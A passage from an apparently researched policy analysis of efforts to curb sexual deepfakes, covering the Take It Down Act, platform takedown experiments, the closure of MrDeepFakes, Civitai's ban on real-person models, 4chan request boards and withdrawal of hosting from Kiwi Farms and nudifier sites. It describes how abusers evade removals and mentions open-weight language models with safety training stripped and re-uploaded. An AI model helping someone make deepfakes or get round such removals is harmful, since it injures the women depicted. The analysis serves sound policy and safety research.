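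A platform could search for a victim's face instead. It would then have to hold face data on every victim who asked for help, and the search would also find her holiday photographs. A nudity detector would filter those out, but the system still could not tell a fake from a picture she had posted herself. The Integrity Institute, an organisation of people who have worked on platform safety, points out that a platform cannot tell from an image whether the person in it consented.

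The Act requires less than fingerprints can do. It requires platforms to look for known identical copies, which a platform could read as covering only exact duplicates of the file. Someone could avoid that check by saving the picture again. The FTC advises but does not require platforms to use fingerprints to stop deleted pictures from reappearing and to share the fingerprints with StopNCII. Meta's head of women's safety, Cindy Southworth, told Indicator that the company was the first to use the technology on intimate images of adults and had complied with the Act for months before the deadline. These are Meta's own statements, and they don't show how many copies it misses.

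### Reports to X before the Act

The best outside evidence on how platforms treat reports is an experiment on X. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, posted 50 AI-generated nude images and reported 25 under X's policy against non-consensual nudity and 25 as copyright infringement. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but none of the others in more than three weeks.

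Twenty-five reports are few, but the difference is far too large to be chance. If even 11 per cent of nudity reports generally led X to remove the content, all 25 would have failed only about one time in twenty. The experiment tested one platform at one time, so other companies may have done better.

The likely reason for the difference is legal. Under American copyright law, a platform that ignores a valid notice can become liable for the infringement. X faced no such liability for ignoring a report made under its own nudity policy. But most victims of deepfakes cannot rely on copyright, because they did not make the fake and the photographer usually owns the rights to any photograph used in it.

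Copyright notices also work much less well on other sites. In *A Law of One's Own* (2024), Li, Zhang and colleagues examined copyright reports about intimate images across web hosts and found that only 4 per cent of the reported addresses came down within 48 hours. The sites that drew the most reports about non-commercial images were small. X has a business to protect and staff who handle copyright notices, whereas a small site that exists to publish such pictures may ignore a notice or be unreachable. Compliance with the Take It Down Act will probably vary in the same way. The 15 companies that received reminders are the most likely to comply, while the sites that do the most to spread the material have the least to lose by ignoring the law.

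Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on X since the Act took effect. The closest work is a review by Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception. It checked 16 platforms for reporting forms three times between 12 and 19 May 2026 and found some way to report sexual deepfakes on all of them except Apple's App Store. X had added an option that names the Act. On Bluesky, a smaller social network, people seemed to need an account to report anything. Indicator did not test what happened to the reports, so its review does not show whether X has closed the gap that the experiment found between having a form and acting on it.

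Victims' accounts suggest that the gap was not limited to X. Li, Kennon and colleagues (2025), in *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, interviewed 13 people who had reported intimate images of themselves. Platforms held the evidence, received the complaint and decided it, and victims often found the process opaque, hostile and ineffective. Thirteen interviews are too few to show how common such experiences are. *Mapping the Burden* (2026), from Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab, reports that dominant platforms tend to keep a reported picture visible while they check the report. Most also disclose little about removals or what happens to the person who posted the picture, so a victim whose report succeeds may never learn whether that person can still post.

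### Search results and labels

A search engine cannot delete a picture from another site, but it can remove a particular page from its results or rank the whole site lower, so that fewer people reach the picture. This may matter more to a victim than the number of views suggests, because the people who search for her name include employers, colleagues and new acquaintances.

Google has a form for requesting the removal of pages from its results, with an option for pictures that falsely show someone in a sexual act. Google said in July 2024 that after a successful request it also removes duplicates of the picture that its systems find. A newly generated fake is not a duplicate, but demoting the whole site that hosts it can still make it harder to find, because demotion, like a ban, acts on the source and affects every page there, including future ones.

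In the same announcement, Google said that changes to its rankings that year had cut people's exposure to explicit image results in searches for this material by more than 70 per cent. Outsiders cannot check this figure because only Google knows what it showed to whom. Genevieve Oh's count of how often Google searches led to deepfake pornography sites comes from outside the company, but it measures how easy the sites were to find at one time, so it cannot show what demotion changed.

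Reddit's quarantines provide the closest independent measurement of demotion's effects. Reddit hid two forums behind a warning screen and removed them from search, which sharply cut how many new users joined but hardly changed how existing members talked. Demotion should similarly keep away people who are merely curious or who search for a name without looking for pornography, but it should do little about regular users, who know the address. The comparison is imperfect because the warning screen may have caused part of the drop in new users.

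Search results also affect whether victims can get help. In a review described by Indicator, Cornell Tech student Rachel Keels found that advertisements for paid removal services can push platforms' free reporting forms down the page. Some of those services do not specialise in deepfakes.

Provenance labels tell viewers how a picture was made but leave it up and easy to find. A company can attach a signed record to the file, hide a watermark in the pixels, or print a visible notice beside the post. The signed record is easy to lose, because many programs discard it when someone takes a screenshot or saves the picture again. Users of open-weight models can remove a watermark or never add one. A missing label therefore does not show that a picture is real.

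Labels help against deception because they give viewers a reason to disbelieve, for example, an AI-made video of a politician. A label on a sexual deepfake might protect a woman's reputation with a colleague who would otherwise have believed the picture, but the picture can humiliate her even when every viewer knows it is fake. Visitors to a deepfake forum are already looking for fakes, so a label there would add nothing. A visible label could also complicate a prosecution. The Act defines a digital forgery as a picture that a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, could not distinguish from a real one, so a defendant might argue that a picture labeled "made with AI" does not meet the definition.

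Measurements of the effects of labels on sexual deepfakes are lacking. X's community notes had no consistent effect on the follower counts of the accounts they corrected, which suggests that a notice beside a post does little to reduce an account's following. This evidence does not show whether viewers believed the posts less.

### False reports and over-removal

Fast removal does harm when the report is false. Someone could use the Act to remove a consensual picture he dislikes, or a newsworthy one that embarrasses him. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that the short deadline, the large fines and the legal protection for mistaken removals amount to a rule of "shoot first, ask questions never". She worries most about trans people, sex workers who post their own pictures, and political speech the administration dislikes. Donald Trump's statement to Congress, "I'm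 going to use that bill for myself too," gave critics some support.

The incentive Pfefferkorn describes can be put in rough numbers. The Act protects a platform from claims over anything it removes in good faith, so a wrong removal costs it perhaps five dollars in lost business and annoyance. Wrongly keeping a picture up can cost 53,088 dollars. If the FTC imposed the full fine for every such mistake, a platform would save money by deleting any picture with more than about a one in 10,000 chance of being non-consensual. The FTC will not fine every mistake, however. If it fined one in a thousand, the expected cost would be about 53 dollars, and deletion would save money only when the chance was above roughly 9 per cent. Over-removal therefore depends heavily on how aggressively the FTC enforces the law, and so far it has only sent letters. Pfefferkorn also expects uneven enforcement, with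 platforms close to the administration, particularly X, facing little consequence.

The Act has fewer protections against misuse of takedown notices than copyright law does. Under copyright law, a person whose post is removed can contest the notice, and someone who knowingly sends a false one can be liable for damages. The Act requires a notice to include a signature, contact details and a statement of good faith, but it sets no penalty for knowingly sending a false one and gives the person who posted the picture no right to object.

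Supporters of quick removal reply that a platform can restore a picture it deleted wrongly but cannot retrieve the copies that people save while it investigates. The Applied Social Media Lab therefore criticises platforms for keeping reported pictures up instead of taking them down first and checking afterwards. *A Law of One's Own* calls for shorter legal deadlines that bind small platforms as well as large ones. The experiment on X also supports such deadlines, since the platform removed nothing without a legal threat.

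This reply is strong for a private person's nude picture, because wrongly removing it for a few days does the public almost no harm. It is weaker for a sex worker who loses income each time someone reports her, or for a picture that matters to an election that week. No one knows how often such cases arise, and the Act does not require platforms to publish how many requests they receive, how many they grant or how many turn out to be false.

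## Closing the places where deepfakes and the models behind them are shared

Deleting one fake does not remove the forum where someone posted it or the model that produced it. Closing the forum or withdrawing the model would also affect every later fake, unless users could quickly find a replacement. Reddit closed the first large deepfake forum in 2018, and its successor, MrDeepFakes, shut down in May 2025. That same month Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people.

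### From r/deepfakes to MrDeepFakes

Reddit banned r/deepfakes in February 2018, under public pressure, and updated its rules against involuntary pornography. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro report that MrDeepFakes opened about a week later, and Ding and colleagues report that many of the banned members went there. By comparison, the moderators of r/The_Donald had eight months to prepare their own site, and about half as many people posted there as had posted in the subreddit. Nobody appears to have made a similar count for r/deepfakes.

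The new site combined a video library with a forum where makers advised one another. Users also bought and sold custom deepfakes there, according to a CBS News report on the site's closure. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls it the most prominent marketplace for this material. In November 2023 the site held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people, with more than 1.5 billion views, according to the researchers' figures quoted in NPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025). Celebrity women made up 95.3 per cent of the targets. The site officially barred fakes of private people, but the researchers found hundreds of them.

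The 2018 ban therefore took the forum off Reddit without breaking up the community. It may still have reduced harm, because the tools were spreading anyway and a forum on Reddit would have been easier to find by chance. No one has estimated how large the forum would have grown if it had stayed on Reddit.

MrDeepFakes closed on 4 or 5 May 2025, when a notice on its homepage said that a service provider had withdrawn and that the site had lost data. The notice added, "We will not be relaunching. Any website claiming this is fake." Anyone trying to revive the site under its old name would have had to persuade visitors that the warning did not apply.

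A week earlier, on 28 April, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, and President Trump had already said he would sign it. The timing suggests the supplier left because of the law, but nobody has confirmed this.

### Three other sites after the closure

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro examined what happened on three other sites where people share sexual deepfakes. On the message board 4chan, they studied Adult Requests, where people ask strangers to find or make sexual pictures. They call the other two sites A and B, withholding the real names to avoid sending them visitors. Site A is a pornography forum with a section for fakes of people who meet some standard of fame. Site B is a pornographic image site where users label their own uploads, and they followed three of these labels, "AI-generated", "Fakes" and "Celebrities".

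The researchers counted weekly posts from November 2024 to September 2025, including 23 weeks after the House vote. On sites A and B, they also counted newly active contributors, meaning people who had not posted in the previous two months. They treated the vote and the closure as one event and compared each deepfake section with a synthetic control built from other pornographic sections of the same site. The weekly gap is the actual count minus the synthetic control's.

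| Site and section | Measure | Average weekly gap | Rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, Adult Requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 | 0.100 |
| Site A, fakes | Posts | +737 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Site A, fakes | New contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Site B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1st of 51 | 0.020 |
| Site B, "AI-generated" | New contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 | 0.018 |
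| Site B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 | 0.535 |
| Site B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8th of 48 | 0.167 |

The p-values come from the placebo ranking described earlier. On site A, for example, the fakes section ranked first of 27, which gives 1/27, or 0.037. The number of sections varies between rows because the researchers dropped those that the method could not match well before the event. On 4chan only ten boards remained, so the lowest possible p-value was 0.100.

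The ranking reflects how sharply a section departed from its own earlier pattern. For posts on site A, the average squared gap was 79 times as large after the event as before it, so the typical gap grew about ninefold (√79 ≈ 8.9). The size of the increase also varied widely between sites. Over 23 weeks, site A had about 17,000 extra posts, more than a fifth of everything posted in the fakes section during the study. Extra posts made up about 15 per cent of the posts on the 4chan board and about 5 per cent of those in site B's "AI-generated" category.

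The result for site B is the least convincing evidence about deepfakes. Its "Fakes" label is for pictures altered to look like someone else, close to the definition of a sexual deepfake, and posts under that label did not change significantly. The "AI-generated" label covers anything made with AI tools, including pictures of people who do not exist, so the increase there may reflect a growing supply of AI pornography in general. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also suggest that users may have stopped choosing the "Fakes" and "Celebrities" labels to avoid attention. In that case some deepfakes would have changed category without any change in their number.

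### Whether the activity moved

The researchers conclude that the law and the closure mainly displaced activity to other sites instead of suppressing it. Posting on these sites did not fall, which is strong evidence that neither the new law nor the loss of the leading site deterred people. The evidence for displacement is weaker, because they did not trace accounts from MrDeepFakes to other sites and so cannot show who wrote the extra posts.

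The increase seems too large to have come mainly from people who had posted on MrDeepFakes. That site had 1,880 contributors and 48,734 posts, or about 134 posts a week over seven years. Site A alone gained 737 posts and 111 newly active contributors a week. That is about 2,600 contributors over the period, more than had ever posted on MrDeepFakes. Some people may be counted more than once, and MrDeepFakes was probably busier in its last year than on average. Even so, most of the increase must have come from others, such as former viewers who began posting or people with no connection to the closed site. Some of it might also be old videos saved from MrDeepFakes and reposted, since the study counted posts with pictures or videos without checking whether they were new.

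The demand on 4chan was also different. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read the text of 1,000 opening posts from the Adult Requests board and found that 86.1 per cent asked for a sexual deepfake. Most of these requests seemed to concern private women, whom the posters often described as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates. Such requests would not replace a lost library of celebrity videos. Some people who used to buy custom deepfakes may have moved to 4chan, but the increase there probably had other causes too.

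Site A was the closest substitute for MrDeepFakes because it also required its targets to be well known. But posting in its fakes section began to diverge from the synthetic control in mid-March, seven weeks before MrDeepFakes closed. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis starting from 16 March, the deadline for websites to assess their risks under the UK's Online Safety Act. The average gap between Site A and the synthetic control hardly changed, at 763 posts and 103 contributors a week. The average squared gap after the starting date, divided by the average squared gap before it, rose from 79 to 635 for posts and from 26 to 202 for contributors.

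Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro take this as a sign that the increase is robust, though they cannot tie its start to one date. They suggest that users may have anticipated the American law or reacted to the British one. The much higher ratios also suggest that the pattern changed in March. If so, the closure in May could only have added to or helped sustain an increase that had already begun.

The 4chan result has a different timing problem. An incident took the whole site offline from 14 to 25 April, and the House passed the bill three days after the site came back. Posting on all the boards was still recovering in the weeks that followed. If people who wanted something made for them returned faster than people who came to browse, posting on the Adult Requests board would have risen relative to the other boards even without the law or the closure. That might explain a gap in May, but it is less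 likely to explain one that lasted until September.

Better image generators could explain much of the increase on all three sites. A synthetic control removes growth that affects all the pornography on a site, but not growth limited to the deepfake sections, which is what easier tools would cause. The researchers accept that they cannot fully rule out such confounding, but argue that the size and persistence of the gaps support a causal link with the law and the closure. Better tools would also produce a large and lasting increase, so size and persistence cannot show which explanation is right.

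Treating the law and the closure as one event could also hide a deterrent effect. Fear of prosecution should reduce posting on the surviving sites, while the loss of a rival site should increase it. If the law cut posting on one site by 200 posts a week and the closure sent 900 posts a week there, the study would record only an increase of 700. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro say that their design cannot separate the two effects.

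The study also counts people who post, not people who watch. If MrDeepFakes' 1.5 billion views were spread evenly from its opening to November 2023, the site drew about five million a week. The roughly 840 extra weekly posts on sites A and B would each need about 6,000 views to replace those. The researchers expect the total audience grew, and they call their counts a lower bound because requests for deepfakes were rising. But a man who requests a fake of his coworker is a different kind of user from someone who watches celebrity videos. By the measure of harm in the earlier section on migration, the closure could have reduced total views of deepfakes while posts increased.

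Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro support their reading with a similar case from 2018, when Congress passed two laws against online sex trafficking and two large sites for sex advertisements stopped operating within two weeks. Other researchers found that, within months, advertisements and visits to offshore sites had increased significantly. Those researchers could observe visitors as well as advertisers, so displacement was easier to establish.

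The 2025 evidence suggests that closing the best-known deepfake site does little to reduce how many deepfakes people post when several larger sites stay open and do not remove them. The researchers found no process for removing pictures on site A. The closure may have mattered more for celebrities than for private women, because the closed site was the most popular library of celebrity videos, while private women's pictures mostly circulated elsewhere.

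The June 2026 seizure of CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com could provide a cleaner test because it did not coincide with the passage of a new law. Malwarebytes' *Deepfake posting sites depicting famous women taken down by feds* (2026) reports that the Justice Department used forfeiture powers under the existing Take It Down Act. Nobody appears to have measured the seizure's effects on other sites yet.

### Removing the models

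MrDeepFakes mainly distributed finished videos, but model-sharing sites distribute the means of making deepfakes. One adapter can produce any number of pictures of the woman it copies. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found 34,439 models on Civitai that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since November 2022, and uploaders added almost 2,400 in December 2024 alone. In a closer study of about 2,000 deepfake models on Civitai and Hugging Face, a larger site for models of all kinds, 96 per cent copied women. Not all of the women were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

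Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, reached a similar figure by a different method. They collected data on more than 230,000 Civitai models, including 221,304 adapters, and classed about 15 per cent of the adapters, or roughly 33,000, as copies of real people.

Most of these models broke no clear rule at the time. Civitai's ban on suggestive pictures of real people covered only pictures displayed on the site. An uploader could offer an adapter of an actress with harmless sample pictures, and anyone who downloaded it could then use it for anything on their own computer. Hugging Face did prohibit content published without the consent of the people it represented, but Hawkins and colleagues still found almost 200 deepfake models there, even after leaving out the least used ones.

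Civitai's earlier ban, in August 2024, prohibited requests for content depicting real people, but users kept posting them. The site let users post paid requests, called bounties, for pictures or models. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, examined 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025 and confirmed that 323 asked for a real person, 289 of them women. A notice that only non-sexual pictures of real people were allowed appeared on 86 per cent of the real-person requests without explicit content, but on only 58 per cent of the 24 explicit ones.

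In May 2025, as card payments to the site stopped, Civitai extended its ban to models that copied real people and removed them. The ban covered far more material than any victim could have reported, because one company hosted most of the known supply. But people had already downloaded each model an average of 433 times, and anyone with a copy could upload it elsewhere.

The clearest evidence that copies of deleted models survived comes from 4chan. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected links to models shared on the Adult Requests board between 27 January and 8 March 2026. Of these models, 1,451 had descriptions that openly advertised sexual use, and 864 of those were adapters that copied a particular person. Almost all of the 1,451 came through a single archive, which the researchers do not name, and nearly all the models in that archive had first appeared on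 Hugging Face or Civitai. In 63.0 per cent of cases the original site had deleted the model at least once, but people could still download it.

This does not mean that 63 per cent of deleted models survive, because the researchers began with links that people were sharing and would not have seen a model that disappeared completely. To find the survival rate, someone would have to start from a list of the models on Civitai before the ban and look for each one. The 4chan links contained 864 adapters covering 492 women. That is far fewer adapters than the tens of thousands of models Civitai once offered, but many more copies may be in places that nobody linked to from the board.

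Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, looked for effects of Civitai's ban in a long-running deepfake thread on another 4chan board. They analysed 282,154 posts from 9 June to 21 November 2025 and found a brief rise in mentions of models and other resources in July and August. They suggest that sharing may have moved to 4chan, but their data include no posts from before the ban for comparison, and the rise did not come until two months after it. An exchange from July 2025 gives a better idea of how the ban affected users. One wrote that people had been forced to make new private adapters since the ban, and that he could not find any for two of the women he wanted.

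The ban seems to work much like Reddit's quarantine, which kept newcomers away from a forum without changing its regulars. Civitai had 12 to 13 million visitors a month in late 2024, and any of them could search it for an actress's name. Someone who wants the same adapter now has to know about an archive, and the people who do usually already visit a forum where the link is shared. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro are more doubtful about such obstacles, since dark web markets for drugs and other illegal goods have kept growing although they are hard to find and use. But those markets serve committed buyers, and obstacles should matter more to people who are only curious.

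The same difficulty exists on a larger scale with language models. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 text models on Hugging Face whose safety training someone had deliberately removed. It found an average of 2.4 repackaged copies of each, in separate accounts and formats, which remain available when the original disappears. Three accounts made 52 per cent of the copies, so a host could remove far more by acting against the copiers than against the original authors. A language model sorted the entries and nobody checked its labels. Adapters for images may also spread differently.

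Even a complete ban on person-specific adapters would do little to protect most private women. Adapters matter for celebrities because many photographs of them are available and many people want the same face. Newer tools can work from one photograph without an adapter. In 2026, Cui and colleagues found that 55.8 per cent of the deepfakes on the Adult Requests board showed people who were not celebrities. The most common model was used for 36.4 per cent of the celebrity deepfakes and 18.2 per cent of the others, probably because so many celebrity adapters exist for it. That model and the other most common ones are open-weight, so no company can withdraw them.

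### What a closure still costs

Copies of a model are easy to replace, but people who know how to use one are harder to find. Many visitors to these boards cannot make a deepfake and depend on strangers to do it. Cui and colleagues identified 16,876 requests in 41 days, three-quarters of them for fakes of people who were not celebrities, and matched 22.6 per cent of the requests to a fake in the same thread. Medeiros and colleagues found that only 62 (0.4 per cent) of the 17,702 requests for pictures in the threads they studied received a picture.

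The two rates differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Cui and colleagues compared faces and counted any later fake of the same person in the thread, even if the maker had not replied to the request. Medeiros and colleagues counted only direct replies that their program recognised as supplying something, without looking at pictures. Another reason is that the Adult Requests board exists for requests, while the threads Medeiros and colleagues studied are mainly for people who make pictures themselves. But in both places most requests went unanswered, which means that skilled makers are scarce compared with the people who want their help.

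A few people make a large share of the fakes. Most people on 4chan post anonymously, but Cui and colleagues found 61 who used a name and had posted at least five fakes. Together they made 20.66 per cent of the 24,105 fakes in the dataset. The most productive made 780, and the top ten made about 13 per cent of the total. The 61 also stimulated demand. They started the five threads with the most requests, and requests peaked when the most productive maker opened a new thread. Some makers told requesters that they were more likely to choose a woman if they were given her name and her relationship to the requester.

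These figures do not show how concentrated the work is overall. The other 79 per cent of the fakes came from anonymous posts or from people who posted fewer than five. Hundreds of people could have made them, or the same 61 could have posted some of them anonymously. Removing all 61 would have directly cut output by about a fifth, and possibly by more if requests fell as a result, though the remaining makers would probably have met some of the demand.

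The people who teach others to make deepfakes are also few. Medeiros and colleagues classed only 1.3 per cent of the posts they collected as written by educators, meaning people who share guides or answer technical questions. Of the 391 users they followed who posted under a name, 71 began by talking or asking questions and later posted their own fakes. Forty of those 71 (56.3 per cent) had been in contact with an educator before posting any. Medeiros and colleagues conclude that disrupting educators may deter more abuse than removing pictures.

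That conclusion needs a comparison that the study does not provide. If 56 per cent of the named users who never made a fake had also been in contact with an educator, the contact would not explain why others became makers. People who have already decided to learn are also more likely to ask for help. The researchers call 56.3 per cent a possible lower bound because they could not count makers who had started before June, but the new makers they missed may have been either more or less likely to have had help.

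Removing the community's guides would disrupt it more than closing its threads. Whenever a thread expires, someone opens a new one and posts the same links to guides on other sites. Closing a thread has little effect because the community's instructions and files are stored elsewhere. The community moved to another 4chan board in November 2025, which ended the researchers' data collection. When a guide is removed, someone with the necessary skill has to write it again or find a saved copy. Many guides had disappeared by the time the researchers submitted their paper.

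American law does not reach most of these people. The Take It Down Act does not cover teaching someone to make deepfakes or asking a stranger for one. Some users know this, and one on the same board said he shared pictures in private groups on Session, an encrypted messaging app, because he believed the law did not cover sharing there.

Nudifiers, which customers can use without any skill, depend on a different kind of concentration. Medeiros and colleagues also studied six subreddits about sexual AI pictures and found 3,683 posts and comments that mentioned a nudifier. Two-thirds contained a referral link, which earns the person who posts it free credits when someone else signs up or pays. A thousand users shared these links, an average of only 2.4 times each, so banning them one at a time would achieve little.

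Their rewards, however, come from a few operators. The nudifier that users mentioned most often changed its terms in October 2025 so that it could cancel rewards and remove credits. Mentions of it then fell sharply, and many of the rest were complaints about lost credits. Some users moved to other services. This is a single case, but it suggests that the promotion depended on the rewards. Closing a service and wiping out its credits would have the same effect on the people who had been advertising it.

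People who make deepfakes for individual paying customers need those customers to find them, which limits how well they can hide. Some on 4chan post free fakes as advertisements and put a Discord or Telegram address in their username. Others sell openly on ordinary freelance sites. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* identified 593 offers of AI-made sexual content on Fiverr, 82.8 per cent of which included features that could produce deepfakes. Of the sellers, 74.9 per cent had joined in 2025, a higher rate than in any comparison group. The figure does not show whether they joined after MrDeepFakes closed or had ever used that site, and some of the content involves no real person.

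A seller on Fiverr has an account, reviews and a payment record to lose, just as banned influencers had audiences that they then had to rebuild from scratch. Anonymous makers have none of these. They fulfil strangers' requests for free, for their own amusement, and post in threads that disappear within days. Closing a marketplace therefore hurts people who make a living from their reputation more than it hurts anonymous makers.

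## Withdrawing hosting, payment, advertising and app-store access

A nudifier is a business that needs servers, a web address, a way to take payment and a flow of new customers, and it gets most of these from ordinary companies. If one of them withdraws its service, the nudifier may stop at once, as MrDeepFakes did in May 2025. How long it stays down depends on how easily the operator can find a replacement. Someone who makes deepfakes for strangers with software on his own computer is harder to stop this way, because he needs little that a company could take away.

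### Scarce suppliers and replaceable ones

A website needs several suppliers at once. A registrar provides its domain name, a hosting company runs its servers, and network carriers take its pages to visitors. A site with enemies also needs protection against distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood it with requests until it fails. Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023) point out in *No Easy Way Out* that a teenager can buy such an attack for as little as 10 dollars. If a necessary supplier leaves, the site goes down until the operator replaces it, so the supplier with the fewest substitutes has the most power over the site.

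Suppose a market has $n$ suppliers and each would accept the site with probability $p$, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one accepts is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each supplier has a one in ten chance of accepting an operator, an operator with 100 hosting companies to ask is almost certain to find one that will. With 15 suppliers the chance is 79 per cent, and with two it is 19 per cent.

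The number of providers varies widely between services. Hundreds of companies rent out servers, but there are only about 15 Tier-1 networks, the largest carriers, which pass traffic between other networks. Only two authorities issue security certificates for sites on the dark web, which people reach through special software. Apple and Google control most of the distribution of phone apps.

The formula overstates the operator's chances in one respect, because suppliers do not decide independently. A public campaign can make them all more likely to refuse in the same week. The formula also applies only to suppliers that the service cannot do without. A site that loses its advertising network may grow more slowly, but it stays online.

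### Kiwi Farms

Vu and colleagues studied infrastructure companies' attempt to shut down Kiwi Farms, probably the most extensive such attempt against a forum. Kiwi Farms started in 2013 and is the largest and longest-running forum devoted to harassment. Its members choose targets, often transgender or autistic people, and publish their private details. Some targets have killed themselves. By the end of 2022, about 59,000 people had posted there.

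Many suppliers had already dropped the forum. Hundreds of hosting providers banned it between 2014 and 2019. Google's advertising service, Visa, Mastercard and PayPal all stopped serving it in 2016. Its registrar dropped it in 2021 but gave the owner 14 days to find another. None of this reduced the forum's overall activity.

In August 2022 a forum member sent armed police to a Canadian transgender activist's home by falsely reporting a murder. On 22 August she began a Twitter campaign to get Cloudflare, the American company that protected the forum from cyberattacks, to drop it. Cloudflare replied on 31 August that it would protect lawful customers whatever they published. Three days later it dropped the forum, citing an immediate threat to human life. Other companies then did the same.

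| Date in 2022 | What happened | Effect on the forum |
|---|---|---|
| 23 August | Attackers flooded the site | Posts fell by about 35 per cent and recovered the next day |
| 27–28 August | Network carriers stopped passing on its traffic | Offline for two days |
| 3 September | Cloudflare withdrew | Posts fell by about 20 per cent, and the forum stayed up on a Russian domain |
| 5 September | DDoS-Guard, a Russian competitor of Cloudflare, withdrew | The Russian domain went down |
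| 15 September | DiamWall, a third protection company, and the provider of its .top domain withdrew | Offline from 19 to 26 September |
| 23 October | Zayo, a Tier-1 network, blocked its traffic | Offline from 23 to 29 October |

Cloudflare's withdrawal reduced the forum's posts by only a fifth because DDoS-Guard was ready to take over. Zayo's refusal to carry its traffic halted activity there for a week, but the owner then found other carriers. After 30 October, the forum had only one serious interruption before the end of the year.

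During the outages, members moved to the forum's Telegram channels. On some days in October and November they wrote more messages on the forum and Telegram combined than they had on the forum before the campaign. When the forum returned, they went back to it quickly and the Telegram channels grew quieter. Members wanted their own community back, and activity on Lolcow Farm, the forum's main competitor, which had similar content, did not change significantly.

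The campaign also drew attention to the forum for a few days. After Cloudflare dropped the forum, Google searches for it rose sevenfold and visits rose by about half. As each domain went down, visitors tried the next one. By 22 October almost all visitors were using the original address again, but there were about half as many visits as before. Daily posts, threads and active users also fell by about half. Vu and colleagues compared the months before and after 3 September without a control group, but the forum had been growing steadily, so the comparison is unlikely to exaggerate the loss.

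They report that about half of the core members stayed, while 87 per cent of casual members left. But the two groups together include all 57,589 people who had posted on the forum since 2013, so someone who wrote two posts in 2015 and never came back counts as a casual member who left in 2022. The campaign probably did drive off a larger share of casual members than of committed ones, but these figures don't reliably measure the difference.

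The forum also gained 1,488 newcomers, who eventually posted about as often as the core members. The toxicity scores of their posts more than doubled for about two weeks, then fell to the level of older members' posts. Vu and colleagues could not measure whether harassment of the forum's targets fell.

The campaigners lost interest long before the owner did. They posted nearly 900 tweets on 25 August, fewer than 100 a day a few weeks later, and almost none two weeks after that. The activist who had started the campaign tweeted, "Kiwi Farms is dead, and I am moving on to the next campaign." Meanwhile, the owner wrote his own software to defend the site against attacks and moved it to a hosting company he had founded. Because he needed only one willing company at a time, campaigners would have had to put pressure on each new supplier.

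A supplier can also be reluctant to act when a customer has few alternatives. In May 2023 Harica, a Greek company that is one of the two issuers of dark web certificates, said it would revoke the forum's certificates because of harassment linked to suicides. It postponed the decision the next day, after someone pointed out how few alternatives the forum had. A hosting company can assume that a customer it drops will find another host, but the forum might have had little chance of replacing Harica's certificates.

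Activity on Kiwi Farms had halved, but it later returned to its earlier level for a time, and the forum then moved mainly to the dark web between May and July 2023. Vu and colleagues doubt that a regulator could have done better, because it would have needed a court order against each supplier in turn and the forum's owner could have moved faster than the courts. They conclude that cutting off suppliers is unlikely to work unless someone also arrests, deters or exhausts the person who keeps the site running. The owner had publicly condemned crimes such as sending police to people's homes, which made him hard to prosecute.

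### Operators who want money

Kiwi Farms survived for years without card payments or advertising, so its owner was probably not running it mainly for profit. An operator who was would probably quit once the site stopped making money. The closest comparisons to such operators are criminal services, which have had assets seized as well as losing suppliers.

Takedowns have had mixed results. Vu and colleagues cite studies of police action against websites that sell DDoS attacks, including several the FBI took down in 2018. The number of attacks fell significantly, but the market soon recovered. The drug trade split among several smaller markets after the FBI closed Silk Road, and successors to Raid Forums, which hackers used, appeared after the FBI seized it. Sex advertising likewise moved offshore in 2018.

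In all these cases the customers were still there after the takedown, and someone else could earn money by serving them. Profit can therefore make the trade harder to stop, even if it makes an individual operator easier to discourage.

### What nudifiers earn and who supplies them

In July 2025 Lakatos and Mantzarlis, writing for Indicator, reviewed 85 websites that sell sexual deepfakes. Together the sites averaged 18.5 million visitors a month and might have earned up to $36 million a year. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and 53 let customers sign in with a Google account.

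That upper estimate is about 35,000 dollars a month for the average site. Suppose an operator earning this much loses his host every three months, is offline for a week each time and spends 5,000 dollars on moving. He loses about 13,000 dollars of the 105,000 he would otherwise earn that quarter, or 12 per cent, so he still has a strong incentive to continue. A small site that earns 1,000 dollars a month would lose more than it took in. Repeated withdrawals of hosting could therefore close small services while leaving the large ones, which have most of the customers.

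The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) covers a larger group of 181 sites, which together averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. The most popular site had over 9 million. The institute also counted face-swap, video and clothes-changing tools that people can misuse, so the higher total does not mean that the trade doubled in a year.

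The sites had a similar dependence on a few large companies. Cloudflare served 104 of the 181 sites and Vercel, another American company, served 28. The institute found no sign that these companies knew what they were supporting. Many sites also seemed to share an operator. Among 28 that the researchers examined closely, at least 12 groups of domains shared a site icon. One set of nine domains used a single internet address. A supplier that looks for an operator's other domains when it receives a complaint could remove several at once.

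A company that serves most of a market may still be easy to replace, though. If Cloudflare dropped every nudifier, it would disrupt more than half of the sites, but they could move to a competitor, as Kiwi Farms did. The institute adds that the sites' modern software makes such moves quick. Cloudflare's size would matter most if other companies followed its example.

### Following the money

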